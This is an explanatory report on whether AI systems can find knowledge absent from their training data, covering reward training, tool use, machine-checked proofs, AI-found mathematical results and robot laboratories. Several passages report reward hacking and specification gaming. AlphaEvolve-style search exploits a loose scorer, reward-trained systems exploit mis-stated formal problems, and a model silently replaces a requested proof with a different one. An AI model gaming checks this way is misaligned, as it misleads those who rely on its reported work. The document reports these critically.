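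*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) argues that any gain comes with some loss. In its mathematical model, training shifts probability among a fixed set of strategies. Suppose one strategy solves 80 problems out of 100, another solves the other 20, and the AI uses them 60% and 40% of the time. If training changes those shares to 95% and 5%, pass@1 rises from 56% to 77%, but pass@10 falls from 99.9% to 88% because the AI now rarely tries the second strategy.

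Liu proves that if each strategy is the only one that solves certain problems, every gain in pass@1 makes some problem harder. If one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem, the model can switch to it without making any problem harder. The theorem also takes the list of strategies as fixed, so it assumes that training creates no new ones, which is the point in dispute. Liu did not train a language model to test the theorem.

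Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, examined where in a model's text the gain from reward training arises. They trained a model with 4 billion parameters, which raised its accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then ran the base model and the trained model side by side and compared the token that each ranked first at every position. The base model chose the next token as usual unless the two differed, in which case the combined system used the trained model's choice. It did this at only about 4% of positions, but its accuracy reached 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain from training.

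Some of the improvement came simply from opening answers with "Alright", as the trained model did. Making the base model do the same raised its accuracy to 13.2%. Other habits did not transfer. The trained model often wrote "Wait" before checking its work, but a rule that inserted the word at fixed points cut the base model's accuracy to 4.5%. Zhang and colleagues also examined successful answers to problems that the base model had always failed, and found that about three-quarters of the borrowed changes were ordinary differences in wording. Training seems to have taught the model which choice suits the context, and no simple rule they tried could reproduce that.

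The combined system also solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the base model. Its lead over the base model could be due to chance. The trained model's own pass@256 therefore understates the value of what it learned, but Zhang and colleagues stress that the result does not show that training created new lines of reasoning.

### Where training has added skills

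The best evidence that reward training can add a skill comes from tasks on which the starting model was weak. Of the 48 questions that ProRL solved and its base model did not, 39 were outside mathematics. On three kinds of puzzle (patterns in a row of cells, moving boxes and colouring a graph with 20 points), an earlier version of ProRL stayed ahead of the base model even at the largest number of attempts that Wu and colleagues tried. This fits an argument by ProRL's developers that base models match trained ones mainly in subjects they already know well. After reward training, a smaller model, OLMo-2 with 1 billion parameters, solved 83 mathematics questions that it had not solved before, about 10% of its new total, but failed on 104 that it had solved before.

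Longer training does not reliably help. In a run that Wu and colleagues followed for 300 steps, the share of olympiad problems the model solved within 256 attempts fell from 88.0% to 79.7%. On two other tests, the model made small gains partway through and later lost them.

Training on solutions from another source has a better record than reward training at extending what a base model can solve. Wu and colleagues compared reward training with training on worked solutions, using the same starting model and the same collection of problems. On the Minerva benchmark, reward training scored higher with one attempt per problem, at 40.8% against 36.0%. With 256 attempts, training on worked solutions scored 66.9%, compared with 55.2% for reward training and 63.2% for the base model. Yue and colleagues also found a gain over the base model from distillation, in which a model learns from the written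 reasoning of a stronger one. A small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 did better than its base model at every number of attempts they tried.

Distillation teaches a student model skills that are new to it but that its teacher already had. A system has to explore to find something new to humanity. Reward training can support this in principle, since AlphaZero learned superhuman play from its own games. Yue and colleagues suggest that language models explore poorly because the number of possible texts is vast and because the models usually write one long answer without feedback from an environment.

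These experiments used fairly small models, and the results may not hold for the largest commercial ones, which have had far more reward training. For the models tested, RLVR mostly made rare successes common, while adding some new successes and losing others. For anyone who can check only one answer, that is still valuable, because a rise from 12% to 96% on the first attempt matters more to them than whether the model succeeds within 2,048 attempts.

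### What a tool call adds

Tools can return results that the model could not have produced in any realistic number of attempts. *What Are Tools Anyway?* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure. The model writes the name of a tool and its inputs, for example to request today's weather. The surrounding software pauses the model, runs the tool and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there.

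Lin and Xu prove that this extends a model's practical reach. They imagine a problem whose solution contains a value H(x). H is a random oracle, an imaginary black box that returns a random string of m bits for each new input, and the same string if anyone repeats the input. A model without the tool can only guess the string, with a 2⁻ᵐ chance of being right. For m = 20, that is about one in a million, and even 256 guesses would succeed only once in about 4,000 tries. A model with the tool gets the string in one call. If y is a complete solution that includes the string, the two probabilities are related by

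P(y without the tool) = 2⁻ᵐ × P(y with the tool)

For any threshold ε, a large enough m brings the first probability below ε while the second stays above it. Noisy tools such as web search work much the same way, as long as they return something the model could not have predicted.

The proof uses a random oracle for convenience, which makes the missing value a fact that the model cannot derive, like a stranger's telephone number. A model could, however, carry out an ordinary computation in writing if it had enough room.

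Lin and Xu therefore add an argument about token budgets. Suppose a solution requires checking ten million numbers. A program can do this with a loop of a few dozen tokens, and the loop would be hardly any longer for a billion numbers. Doing the same check in words takes at least one token per number, and the models in their experiments could write at most 16,384 tokens. For any token budget, some problems are so large that only a system with a code interpreter can carry out the method within the budget. However, the program also has to finish running, and an ordinary computer could not finish a loop over 2¹⁰⁰ cases in the age of the universe, even though that loop is just as short to write.

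To test these arguments, Lin and Xu gave Qwen3-8B a Python interpreter and reward training in which it could use it. They compared the result with plain Qwen3-8B on 512 difficult competition problems:

| Attempts per problem | With Python | Text only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.3% | 35.9% |
| 16 | 72.3% | 55.7% |
| 256 | 82.0% | 68.4% |

Within 256 attempts, the system with Python solved 15.4% of the whole problem set that the text-only model could not, and failed on 1.8% that the text-only model could solve. The gap did not close as the number of attempts grew, unlike the gaps in most of the RLVR experiments. But the two systems differed in training as well as in tools. The tool is the more likely cause of the lead at 256 attempts, since reward training on text alone tends to lower the share of problems solved within that many attempts. This comparison would have been a cleaner test if it had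 included a text-only model with the same training.

The interpreter also helped with problems that seemed poorly suited to computation. Lin and Xu had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rate how well each problem suited a standard algorithm. Even in the least suitable groups, the system with Python was about 9 percentage points ahead at 256 attempts. It sometimes used short programs to test a conjecture before looking for an argument.

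The model combined reasoning and computation on a problem about polygons with m sides of one length and n sides of another, with all their corners on a circle whose radius is the sum of the two lengths. The task was to count the possible pairs (m, n), with both numbers at most 100. The model reduced the geometry to one equation with one unknown, then wrote a program that relied on this equation to test all 10,000 pairs and counted 940 that were possible. Because the program searched for solutions numerically, its count was not a proof.

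The theorem does not guarantee that a system will find such an equation or the right question to ask. In the proof, the problem specifies which value the model has to look up. A scientist who wants to know why a battery fails isn't told what to look for, and must choose among many possible calculations and measurements. Using a tool more often does not solve this. When Lin and Xu trained the system to call the interpreter earlier, its average number of calls per problem rose from 1.3 to 3.3, but its accuracy on the 2025 AIME problems did not measurably change.

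### Code, search, memory and sensors

Wang and colleagues sort tools by whether they compute something, perceive something or act on the world, and some do more than one. A search engine computes which documents match a query and also fetches them. For the question of discovery, it is more useful to ask where the result comes from:

| Tool | What it supplies | What it cannot supply |
|---|---|---|
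| Code interpreter | Consequences of the data and rules it receives | Facts that those data and rules do not determine |
| Search | Information that somebody has recorded | Observations that nobody has made |
| External memory | Earlier results, for later use | Anything that nobody stored there |
| Sensor | New observations | An explanation of them |

Of these, only a sensor could supply an unmeasured digit of the gravitational constant, for example.

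In search, or retrieval, the model usually writes a query, a separate program ranks documents by how well they match it, and the best passages go into the text that the model reads. This gives the model information about events after its training data ends. It also helps with older facts because, as Wang and colleagues note, models do not reliably remember everything they trained on. If a passage contains h bits that the model could not have predicted, the model's chance of writing it without search is about 2⁻ʰ, by the same reasoning as for the random oracle.

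A retrieved fact is new to the model, but somebody has already recorded it. The model can still find something new to humanity by combining that fact with another source, as with the 1808 sketchbook in the previous section. Search also returns false and outdated documents, and a model that trusts them will build on their errors.

External memory helps compensate for a model's fixed parameters and limited context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. A system can save results in files or a database and read back only what it needs. Lin and Xu argue that this makes some methods practical for the first time. For example, a search through ten million puzzle positions has to track which ones it has already visited, and that list would not fit in the context window. A research system can likewise record a failed experiment and avoid repeating it weeks later. But false notes also persist,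 and the system may later treat them as established. Lin and Xu ran experiments only with code and extend their argument informally to search, memory and interactive environments.

A sensor can supply information that no document contains, but only if the reading is new. A model that queries an online weather service for the temperature gets a measurement that someone else's instrument has already made. If a system can also act, by heating a sample or changing a voltage, it can create conditions that nobody has observed and measure what happens. Each reading then takes time and uses up materials, so a badly chosen experiment wastes much more than a bad line of code does.

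## Mathematics and algorithms, where a machine can check the answer

Mathematicians can make discoveries without new measurements, because the axioms already determine which theorems follow. Checking an answer is also often much easier than finding it. In 1903 Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is not prime by multiplying 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287 on a blackboard. He said that finding those two factors had taken him three years of Sundays. A system that can check answers by program can make an enormous number of bad guesses, because it can discard them without taking up anyone's time. The program also picks out the right answer, whereas pass@k only measures how often at least one of k attempts is right.

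### Searching for better programs

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, looks for good solutions to problems that people can express as code. It works in a loop:

1. A person supplies a starting program and a scorer, which is a second program that runs any candidate and returns a number.
2. Language models read some of the best programs so far and propose changes to them.
3. The scorer runs each new program.
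4. The system keeps the high scorers, along with some that differ from them, and starts the next round from these.

Google DeepMind says the loop runs unattended. Most reward training on mathematics requires someone to know the best answer in advance, but here the scorer only has to identify a better one.

The bin-packing rule from the first section came from AlphaEvolve's forerunner, FunSearch, which changed one short function at a time. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes et al., 2023) describes the system. FunSearch's best-known result concerns an eight-dimensional grid with three positions along each axis, 6,561 points in all. The problem is to choose as many points as possible with no three in a line, where lines may wrap around the edges. The largest known set had 496 points, and FunSearch wrote a program that builds one with 512.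 A computer can confirm this by checking, for each of the roughly 130,000 pairs of chosen points, that the third point on their line is not in the set.

In 2025 AlphaEvolve found a faster way to multiply matrices, the grids of numbers that computers multiply constantly in graphics and AI. The schoolbook method for two 4-by-4 matrices uses 64 multiplications, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method uses 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that uses 48 for matrices of complex numbers, which anyone can check by multiplying out the algebra. The saving grows when a program repeatedly splits a large matrix into 4-by-4 blocks. For matrices with 4,096 rows, the new method uses about 12% fewer multiplications than Strassen's.

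But the search finds whatever scores well, which may not be what the person who wrote the scorer wanted. Suppose a problem needs a function that is never negative between 0 and 1, and the scorer tests it at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. The function −sin²(100πx) passes because it is zero at all 101 test points, but it is negative everywhere in between. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and colleagues encountered loopholes of this kind when they tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025).

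Even a perfect scorer can confirm only that a valid set of 512 points exists, not that every larger set fails or that a statement holds for all whole numbers, because those claims need a proof.

### How Lean checks a proof

Human referees struggle with long proofs. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, that no way of packing equal spheres is denser than the way greengrocers stack oranges. After four years, a panel of twelve referees was only "99% sure" the proof was correct, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*. Hales then set out to have a computer check every step, which took until 2014.

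Many mathematicians now use Lean, a programming language from 2013, to check their work by machine. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) attributes Lean's appeal partly to trust, because people who have never met can build on one another's work without rechecking it.

In Lean, a theorem is a precise statement in code, and its proof is an object that the computer can check against the statement. For example, the proof that two even numbers have an even sum is a function whose inputs are two numbers m and n, a number a with a proof that m = a + a, and a number b with a proof that n = b + b. The function returns a + b and a derivation of m + n = (a + b) + (a + b) in which every step uses a rule of arithmetic. If a step uses a rule that does not apply, Lean rejects the proof.

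Lean does this in two layers. The first is large and translates what the user wrote, including shortcuts, into a minimal logical language. The second, a small layer called the kernel, only checks the translated proof. The kernel applies the same checks whoever wrote the proof, so a proof that passes is just as reliable even if the model's other 999 attempts failed.

The kernel is also software and has had bugs, so programmers have written versions of it in several languages. A bug in one version is unlikely to occur in another, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains.

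### Why people must still check the statement

Lean confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a person has to check that it is the intended statement. Fermat's Last Theorem holds that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. If someone leaves out "positive" in the formal version, 0³ + 1³ = 1³ disproves it, and Lean will accept the disproof. Reward training can make systems exploit such errors more often, because doing so earns the same reward as solving the intended problem.

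In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, proposed four tests for any claim that a computer has checked a proof. Eight days later, mathematicians had to apply them to a claim about the most famous open problem in their field.

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, holds that all the zeros of a particular function (the inputs for which it returns zero), apart from some trivial ones, lie on a single line. If so, the number of primes strays as little as possible from the formula that estimates it. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude, written in 17 million lines of Lean code. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that he chose the approach and Claude supplied key steps, some of which he did not yet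 fully understand.

A day later, Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof passed all four tests:

1. The formal statement is correct. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had vetted it, and Alpöge did not write it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same file.
3. The code proves that exact statement, and not a lookalike somewhere in its 17 million lines. Volunteers put Mathlib's statement in a separate file, and two programs confirmed that it matched the theorem.
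4. The proof does not exploit a flaw in Lean. Several independent checkers accepted it. Two of them come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false theorem, provided that ordinary set theory is sound.

This is very strong evidence that the hypothesis is true. It is also a strong counterexample to the claim that AI cannot help find what is absent from its training data, although an expert steered the work. Claude had less help with an earlier result, described in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026). In August 2026, an Anthropic employee with no mathematical training asked an unreleased version to work on the hypothesis and left every mathematical choice to it. It coordinated about sixty helper agents and wrote some 31 million tokens. It did not prove the hypothesis, but it proved that more than 66% of the zeros lie on the line, up from the previous best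 of about 42%. Human mathematicians then condensed the argument, and a later proof by a different method gave the same figure.

Checking that a formal statement matches the original problem is harder when nobody has written the statement in advance. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had proved the mathematical existence of Yang–Mills theory, the equations behind three of the four fundamental forces. A committee of five outside physicists took until 10 November to declare themselves satisfied that the Lean statement matched the problem. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the committee published about a million lines of code but not the 1,147-page written proof, which its members "do not claim to fully understand".

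### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For a fluid that nobody can compress, with velocity u, pressure p and viscosity ν, they are

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f,  ∇ · u = 0

The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid. The right side adds up the effects of pressure differences, viscosity (which smooths out the motion) and any outside force f. The second equation means that the fluid keeps its volume.

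Mathematicians want to know whether a flow that starts smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which they call a blowup. Real water cannot do that, so a blowup would mean that the equations had stopped describing the fluid. The Clay Mathematics Institute, a US foundation, offers a million dollars for a proof of any one of four statements about fluids in three dimensions:

| Statement | Where the fluid is | Outside force | What it claims |
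|---|---|---|---|
| A | All of space | None | Smooth flows stay smooth |
| B | A repeating box | None | Smooth flows stay smooth |
| C | All of space | Allowed, if smooth | Some flow breaks down |
| D | A repeating box | Allowed, if smooth | Some flow breaks down |

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof of C and D in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). In the construction, a smooth force acts on a fluid at rest. A vortex forms, spirals inward and stretches into a thin strand, and its speed grows without limit while its total energy stays finite. Because the force remains smooth, the infinite speed must come from the fluid's own motion.

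This proof does not settle A or B, because a fluid might break down under a carefully designed force and still stay smooth when no force acts on it. Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that most people mean the version without a force when they talk about the Navier–Stokes problem.

About 10,000 agents working in parallel produced the proof, using an internal model that OpenAI describes as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. They could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their group. They finished in about 88 hours, after sending 2.7 million messages and generating 130 billion output tokens, or roughly 13 million per agent. GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to write and check the Lean version. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". That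 fits figures from the programmer Simon Willison, which imply about $6.5 million for 130 billion tokens at Astra's public prices.

OpenAI's staff gave different statements of the problem to separate groups of agents, and also set some easier problems. On one of these, nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to find a blowup without outside force in the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. The staff then judged Navier–Stokes the most promising target, moved agents to it from other problems and gave them the Euler result. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas and pass them between groups. By this account, the agents did the mathematics and people made several decisions about where to search.

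The agents could also draw on earlier human work. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed a way to produce blowups with a rough outside force. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge spent about a year extending it to smooth forces, with help from Claude and Codex. In mid-August they proved a blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth force, and published the proof shortly before OpenAI's announcement.

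### The dispute over Buckmaster's drafts

Buckmaster had put drafts of this work into Codex, and he suspected that his unpublished ideas had reached the system that solved the larger problem. OpenAI trains its models on user interactions. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career* reports that he asked the company about this and got no answer.

OpenAI denied this, saying in its announcement that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before it was published, and that nobody had accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It said it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models, but considered this unlikely. According to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, OpenAI later said an internal investigation had confirmed that Buckmaster's prompts "could not have influenced the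 system in any way, including through training".

Buckmaster and Alpöge's Euler result needs an outside force and OpenAI's does not, which counts against simple copying. But Buckmaster disputes the claim by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the approaches appear to be different. Outsiders cannot inspect OpenAI's training data or logs, which could settle the matter, just as they cannot inspect the evidence Anthropic holds about its enzyme system.

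OpenAI admits that the pair's work influenced it in one way. The company began the project on 1 September after hearing a rumour that two Millennium problems had been solved, and it later realised that the rumour was about Buckmaster and Alpöge. The rumour prompted OpenAI to spend millions of dollars on the search but gave it no mathematics to use.

### Where verification stands

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result from the first day. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compared the Lean code with the 166-page written proof that OpenAI had also released, and found that the code is not a translation of the proof, although many readers had assumed it was.

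In a small example, they gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof that the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and they asked the model to write that argument in Lean. The model returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). The code correctly proves the theorem, but it does not support the written argument.

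The Navier–Stokes paper and its code also differ. One lemma in the paper controls a function by using four extra derivatives, while the closest theorem in the code needs five and is therefore weaker. Elsewhere, the code reaches a different bound by a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that, in general, translating ambiguous mathematical prose faithfully is harder than Turing's halting problem. Their result concerns the worst case, and experts can still compare a particular paper with its code.

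Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Anders Hansen, one of the three, thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. The theorem is therefore better supported than the paper meant to explain it. The Clay institute said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that it would not rush its review. Its rules require at least two years in print and general acceptance by mathematicians before it considers a solution for the prize, which OpenAI does not intend to claim.

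Buckmaster and Alpöge released a 79-page paper on 20 November, the same day as the Riemann proof, in which they claim to have found a blowup that needs no outside force, Hindustan Times reports. That would be a stronger result than OpenAI's. But a key step depends on a numerical data file that they did not release with the paper, so in late November nobody outside their team could fully check it.

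### How often these systems succeed

Companies announce the problems their systems solve. In summer 2026 OpenAI published proofs for ten problems whose main results had not advanced for at least a decade, and claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent as much on and failed to solve. A system that succeeds one time in 20 would have to attempt about 200 problems to produce ten proofs, which would cost $400,000 at $2,000 per problem.

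A fairer test fixes the problems in advance. In February 2026 a group of mathematicians ran First Proof, a set of ten research problems whose solutions they had kept unpublished. Google DeepMind reports that its system Aletheia achieved the best result, solving six within the week allowed. Aletheia pairs a model that writes proofs in ordinary language with another that checks them for mistakes and sends flawed ones back for revision. Ten problems are too few to measure a success rate precisely, since a score of six is compatible with a true rate from about 26% to 88%. The theorems had also already been proved by the mathematicians, although the model had not seen their proofs.

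Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed more than a thousand problems, and a public database tracks which are still open. For *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026), Tony Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran Aletheia on 700 that the database listed as open. Aletheia's automatic check discarded most of the attempts, and human experts graded 200 answers. They judged 63 correct, but only 13 of those meaningfully addressed the problem.

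The other 50 correct answers mostly solved a trivial reading of the question, like the disproof of Fermat's Last Theorem that uses zero. Of the 13 meaningful answers, eight were already in the literature and five appeared to be new. Those five are less than 1% of the problems the system started with, and the experts had to read 200 answers, 137 of them wrong, to find them.

Formal proofs remove most of the checking that experts would otherwise have to do. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) reports that in another 2026 study, Google DeepMind combined language models with Lean and solved nine open Erdős problems, two of them unsolved for 56 years. No expert has to search a Lean proof for a faulty step, but someone still has to check that each formal statement matches the problem Erdős posed.

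First Proof and the 700-problem screening both date from early 2026, so they probably understate what the newest models can do. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts at once. Xena reports that about 45% came with some Lean code, and that OpenAI has retracted three of the others because of a sign error. The true error rate among those roughly 400 others could be higher, because a retraction requires somebody to read the paper closely enough to find the mistake. The Lean code doesn't establish that the remaining manuscripts are correct either, because nobody had systematically run Buzzard's four tests on it by mid-November. Calculating a success rate would also require a count of the problems that the model tried.

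Gusev and Bernal Neira tried something closer to ordinary research. They gave groups of publicly available coding agents a topic to make progress on, mostly in optimisation theory or physical science, but suggested no ideas. Within weeks the agents had written more than the two researchers could review in months. The researchers found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, and Lean had verified several of the results, but they do not claim that all the agents' work is correct or new.

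### A theory without a check

Theoretical physics uses much of the same mathematics, but a correct derivation does not make a physical theory true. On 25 November 2026, the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran published an 83-page preprint that proposes a new approach to quantum gravity, the theory that would combine Einstein's account of gravity with quantum mechanics. He worked on it extensively with GPT-6 Astra, using about 400 million tokens, and OpenAI provided the computing power.

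The preprint describes gravity in empty space and claims finite answers for calculations that normally give infinity. IO+ reports that the theory also reproduces the accepted formula for the entropy of a black hole, including a known correction, and recovers Einstein's equations at low energies. Both are sensible requirements for any such theory, but physicists already knew these results, and they were almost certainly in the AI model's training data. String theory also reproduces the entropy formula for some black holes, so matching the formula can't show which theory is right.

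Altman praised the perseverance behind Chandrasekaran's preprint, the physicist Jonathan Oppenheim pointed to problems the AI had introduced, and Peter Woit, a critic of speculative physics, called it a "publicity stunt". The preprint has no experimental support and no formal proof to run, whereas the Lean community could settle most doubts about the Riemann proof in a day by running its code.

A formal proof could show that the theory's conclusions follow from its assumptions, but not that gravity obeys those assumptions. Physicists confirmed the predictions of Yang–Mills theory to great accuracy without a proof that it was mathematically sound. But testing quantum gravity directly would probably take energies about a million billion times higher than those of the Large Hadron Collider, the most powerful particle accelerator, so physicists would have to find an indirect effect they can measure.

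## Laboratory experiments planned by AI systems

A chemist has to run a reaction to find out whether an additive improves it, whereas a mathematician can settle a question without experiments. An AI system that can request experiments gets observations that its training data lacked, and how much it learns depends on which experiments it chooses.

### What a well-chosen experiment adds

Suppose an antibiotic kills a certain bacterium above some dose between 0 and 1 milligram, and a researcher wants to locate that threshold to within 1/1,024 of a milligram. If her tests are always correct, ten are enough. She first tests half a milligram. If the bacteria die, the threshold is below that dose, and otherwise it is above. She then tests the middle of the remaining range, and so on. Each test halves the range, so ten tests narrow it by a factor of 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Each test has two equally likely outcomes,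 so it supplies one bit of information, and finding which of 1,024 equal intervals contains the threshold takes log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits.

Now suppose she can only read records of experiments that other people ran at random doses. After n records, the gap between the highest dose that failed and the lowest that worked averages 2/(n + 2) of the whole range, so narrowing it to 1/1,024 takes about 2,000 records. Most of these records don't narrow the gap, because their doses fall outside it, where she already knows the outcome. After 98 records, for example, the gap averages 2% of the range, so the next random dose has about a 98% chance of falling outside it.

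Real tests are sometimes wrong. If each one gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, it supplies at most 0.53 bits, so she needs at least 19 tests on average, still far fewer than 2,000. She needs so few because each result rules out half of the remaining doses. In the row of boxes from the first section, opening an empty box rules out only that box, so choosing the order carefully is no better than opening boxes at random.

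Other questions stay open however many records she reads. Suppose half the yeast cells in a culture contain a lot of some compound, and 80% of these survive an acid bath, compared with 20% of the cells that contain little. One theory is that the compound protects the cells. Another is that an unmeasured stress response protects them and also raises the level of the compound, which has no effect on survival. Every record is equally probable under both theories, so a million more records would not change their relative odds.

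To find out whether the compound protects cells, she can add it to a random sample of them. About 80% of the sample should survive if it does, and about 50%, as in the whole culture, if it does nothing. A hundred cells would almost certainly be enough. The fish-oil trial tested Swanson's hypothesis about Raynaud's disease in the same way. But an experiment like this can only distinguish between theories that somebody has thought of, and it can mislead if the added liquid affects the cells in some other way.

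### How a closed-loop laboratory works

In a closed-loop laboratory, machines carry out the experiments, and the results of one round determine the next. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) traces the idea to 1990, when Jan Żytkow and colleagues first had an AI system control laboratory equipment directly. Ross King later led the work on Adam, a "robot scientist" that studied what yeast genes do. Adam stored rival hypotheses as logical statements, each with a probability. It chose experiments that would distinguish between them, ran the experiments with robots and updated the probabilities. King calls Adam the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge on its own in this way. He is judging his own project, but his team confirmed Adam's conclusions by hand.

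King is also the senior author of a newer yeast study at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, which adds a language model. The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them and learn* describes one pass through its loop:

1. Hypothesis. A program searched about 60,000 recorded relationships in yeast biology for logical rules. Together with measurements of cell chemistry, the rules gave 1,933 candidate hypotheses. The researchers picked some involving five amino acids, and one test asked whether glutamate protects yeast from formic acid.
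2. Protocol. The language model designed an experiment that the laboratory could carry out, and translated it into instructions for the machines.
3. Execution. Robots dispensed the liquids, grew the yeast and took samples. People carried plates between workstations and refilled supplies.
4. Measurement. The machines tracked the yeast's growth, and a mass spectrometer recorded the chemistry inside the cells at the end.
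5. Revision. The results did not support the predicted mechanism. The researchers fed the measurements back into the system, and a statistical model ranked other compounds that might explain resistance better. It pointed to aminoadipate, which yeast uses to make the amino acid lysine, and the system tested that next.

The yeast grew about 7% better in the presence of formic acid for each extra millimole of aminoadipate per litre. The researchers describe this as the first demonstration that aminoadipate protects against formic acid. The study passed peer review at the *Journal of the Royal Society Interface*, but referees don't normally repeat experiments. Other predictions failed, including the prediction that arginine would rescue yeast from lithium. The system stored these failures too, and in one case it dropped a new hypothesis about proline because an earlier control experiment contradicted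 it.

Any step in such a loop can go wrong. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks had GPT-5 design mixtures for making proteins outside living cells. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* reports that supposedly identical samples on the same plate sometimes differed by more than 40%, until Ginkgo's staff adjusted the solutions by hand and brought the median difference down to 17%. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* reports that GPT-5 also once specified a negative amount of water, and the technicians ran the mixtures at a slightly larger volume instead. The biggest improvement began in the third round, when the model gained a computer, internet access and a preprint describing the previous best results, so some of the gain may have come from what it read.

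The best-known dispute is about measurement. In 2023, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and Google DeepMind used an automated laboratory called A-Lab to try to make 57 materials, and it made 36 of them, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家. Other scientists, including the chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop, disputed that any of these were new. They argued that the automatic analysis of X-ray patterns was unreliable, and that many of the supposed new compounds were probably known ones whose atoms were less neatly ordered than predicted. The robots could mix and heat powders, but if the measurement step misidentifies the product, the next round of experiments starts from a false result, and more rounds do not fix the error.

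### An additive for a difficult reaction

Chemists use Chan–Lam coupling to form bonds between carbon and nitrogen, which are common in medicines. The reaction uses copper to join a boronic acid to a molecule containing nitrogen. It has never worked well with primary sulfonamides, which are useful in cancer drugs, antimicrobials and diuretics. The yield, meaning the percentage of the maximum possible product that is obtained, is usually low.

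OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026) describes an attempt to improve Chan–Lam coupling for large-scale manufacturing. OpenAI connected its GPT-5.4 model to Maria, a system built by the Polish company Molecule.one that combines chemistry software with a robotic laboratory. When chemists asked for ways to improve the reaction, GPT-5.4 proposed working on primary sulfonamides and adding a mild oxidant such as TEMPO, a stable compound with an unpaired electron.

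Maria ran 10,080 reactions in two rounds. A chemist doing three a day would need about nine years to run that many. The first round compared ten oxidants, and TEMPO stood out. The second showed that a much cheaper related compound, 4-hydroxy-TEMPO, worked nearly as well. Under the best conditions, the average yield rose from 16.6% to 25.2%, and the share of reactions with a yield above 30% rose from 15.6% to 37.5%. The additive helped with 88% of the boronic acids and 83% of the sulfonamides.

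A yield of 25.2% is still low. Piotr Byrski, Molecule.one's chief executive, told R&D World that yields tend to read lower in such tiny volumes than in larger ones. Picking the best of ten additives from noisy data tends to exaggerate its effect, so the result needed confirming. Chemists repeated the reaction by hand at ordinary laboratory scale with 14 pairs of ingredients. The yield rose for 11 of them and more than doubled for eight. If TEMPO made no difference, at least 11 of the 14 yields would rise by chance about 3% of the time, and eight would more than double much less often.

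The idea combined known uses of TEMPO. According to Stan Jastrzębski, in *The future of autonomous science may be both human-like and machine-like*, chemists already used it in this reaction to test whether free radicals were involved, and in related reactions as an oxidant. Jastrzębski, who led the project for Molecule.one, says GPT-5.4 at first predicted that TEMPO probably would not help and suggested it mainly as a way to study the mechanism. The measurements then showed that it raised the yield. This is an unusually clear case against the claim that a system cannot go beyond its training data, because the model's training data included what chemists knew about TEMPO, and the experiment still gave it a result that contradicted its prediction.

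Jastrzębski calls this "engineered serendipity". He thinks the model would probably have skipped TEMPO if only a few experiments had been possible. The discovery therefore depended at least as much on the number of reactions as on which ones were chosen. He also found some of the model's chemical reasoning unclear or simplistic.

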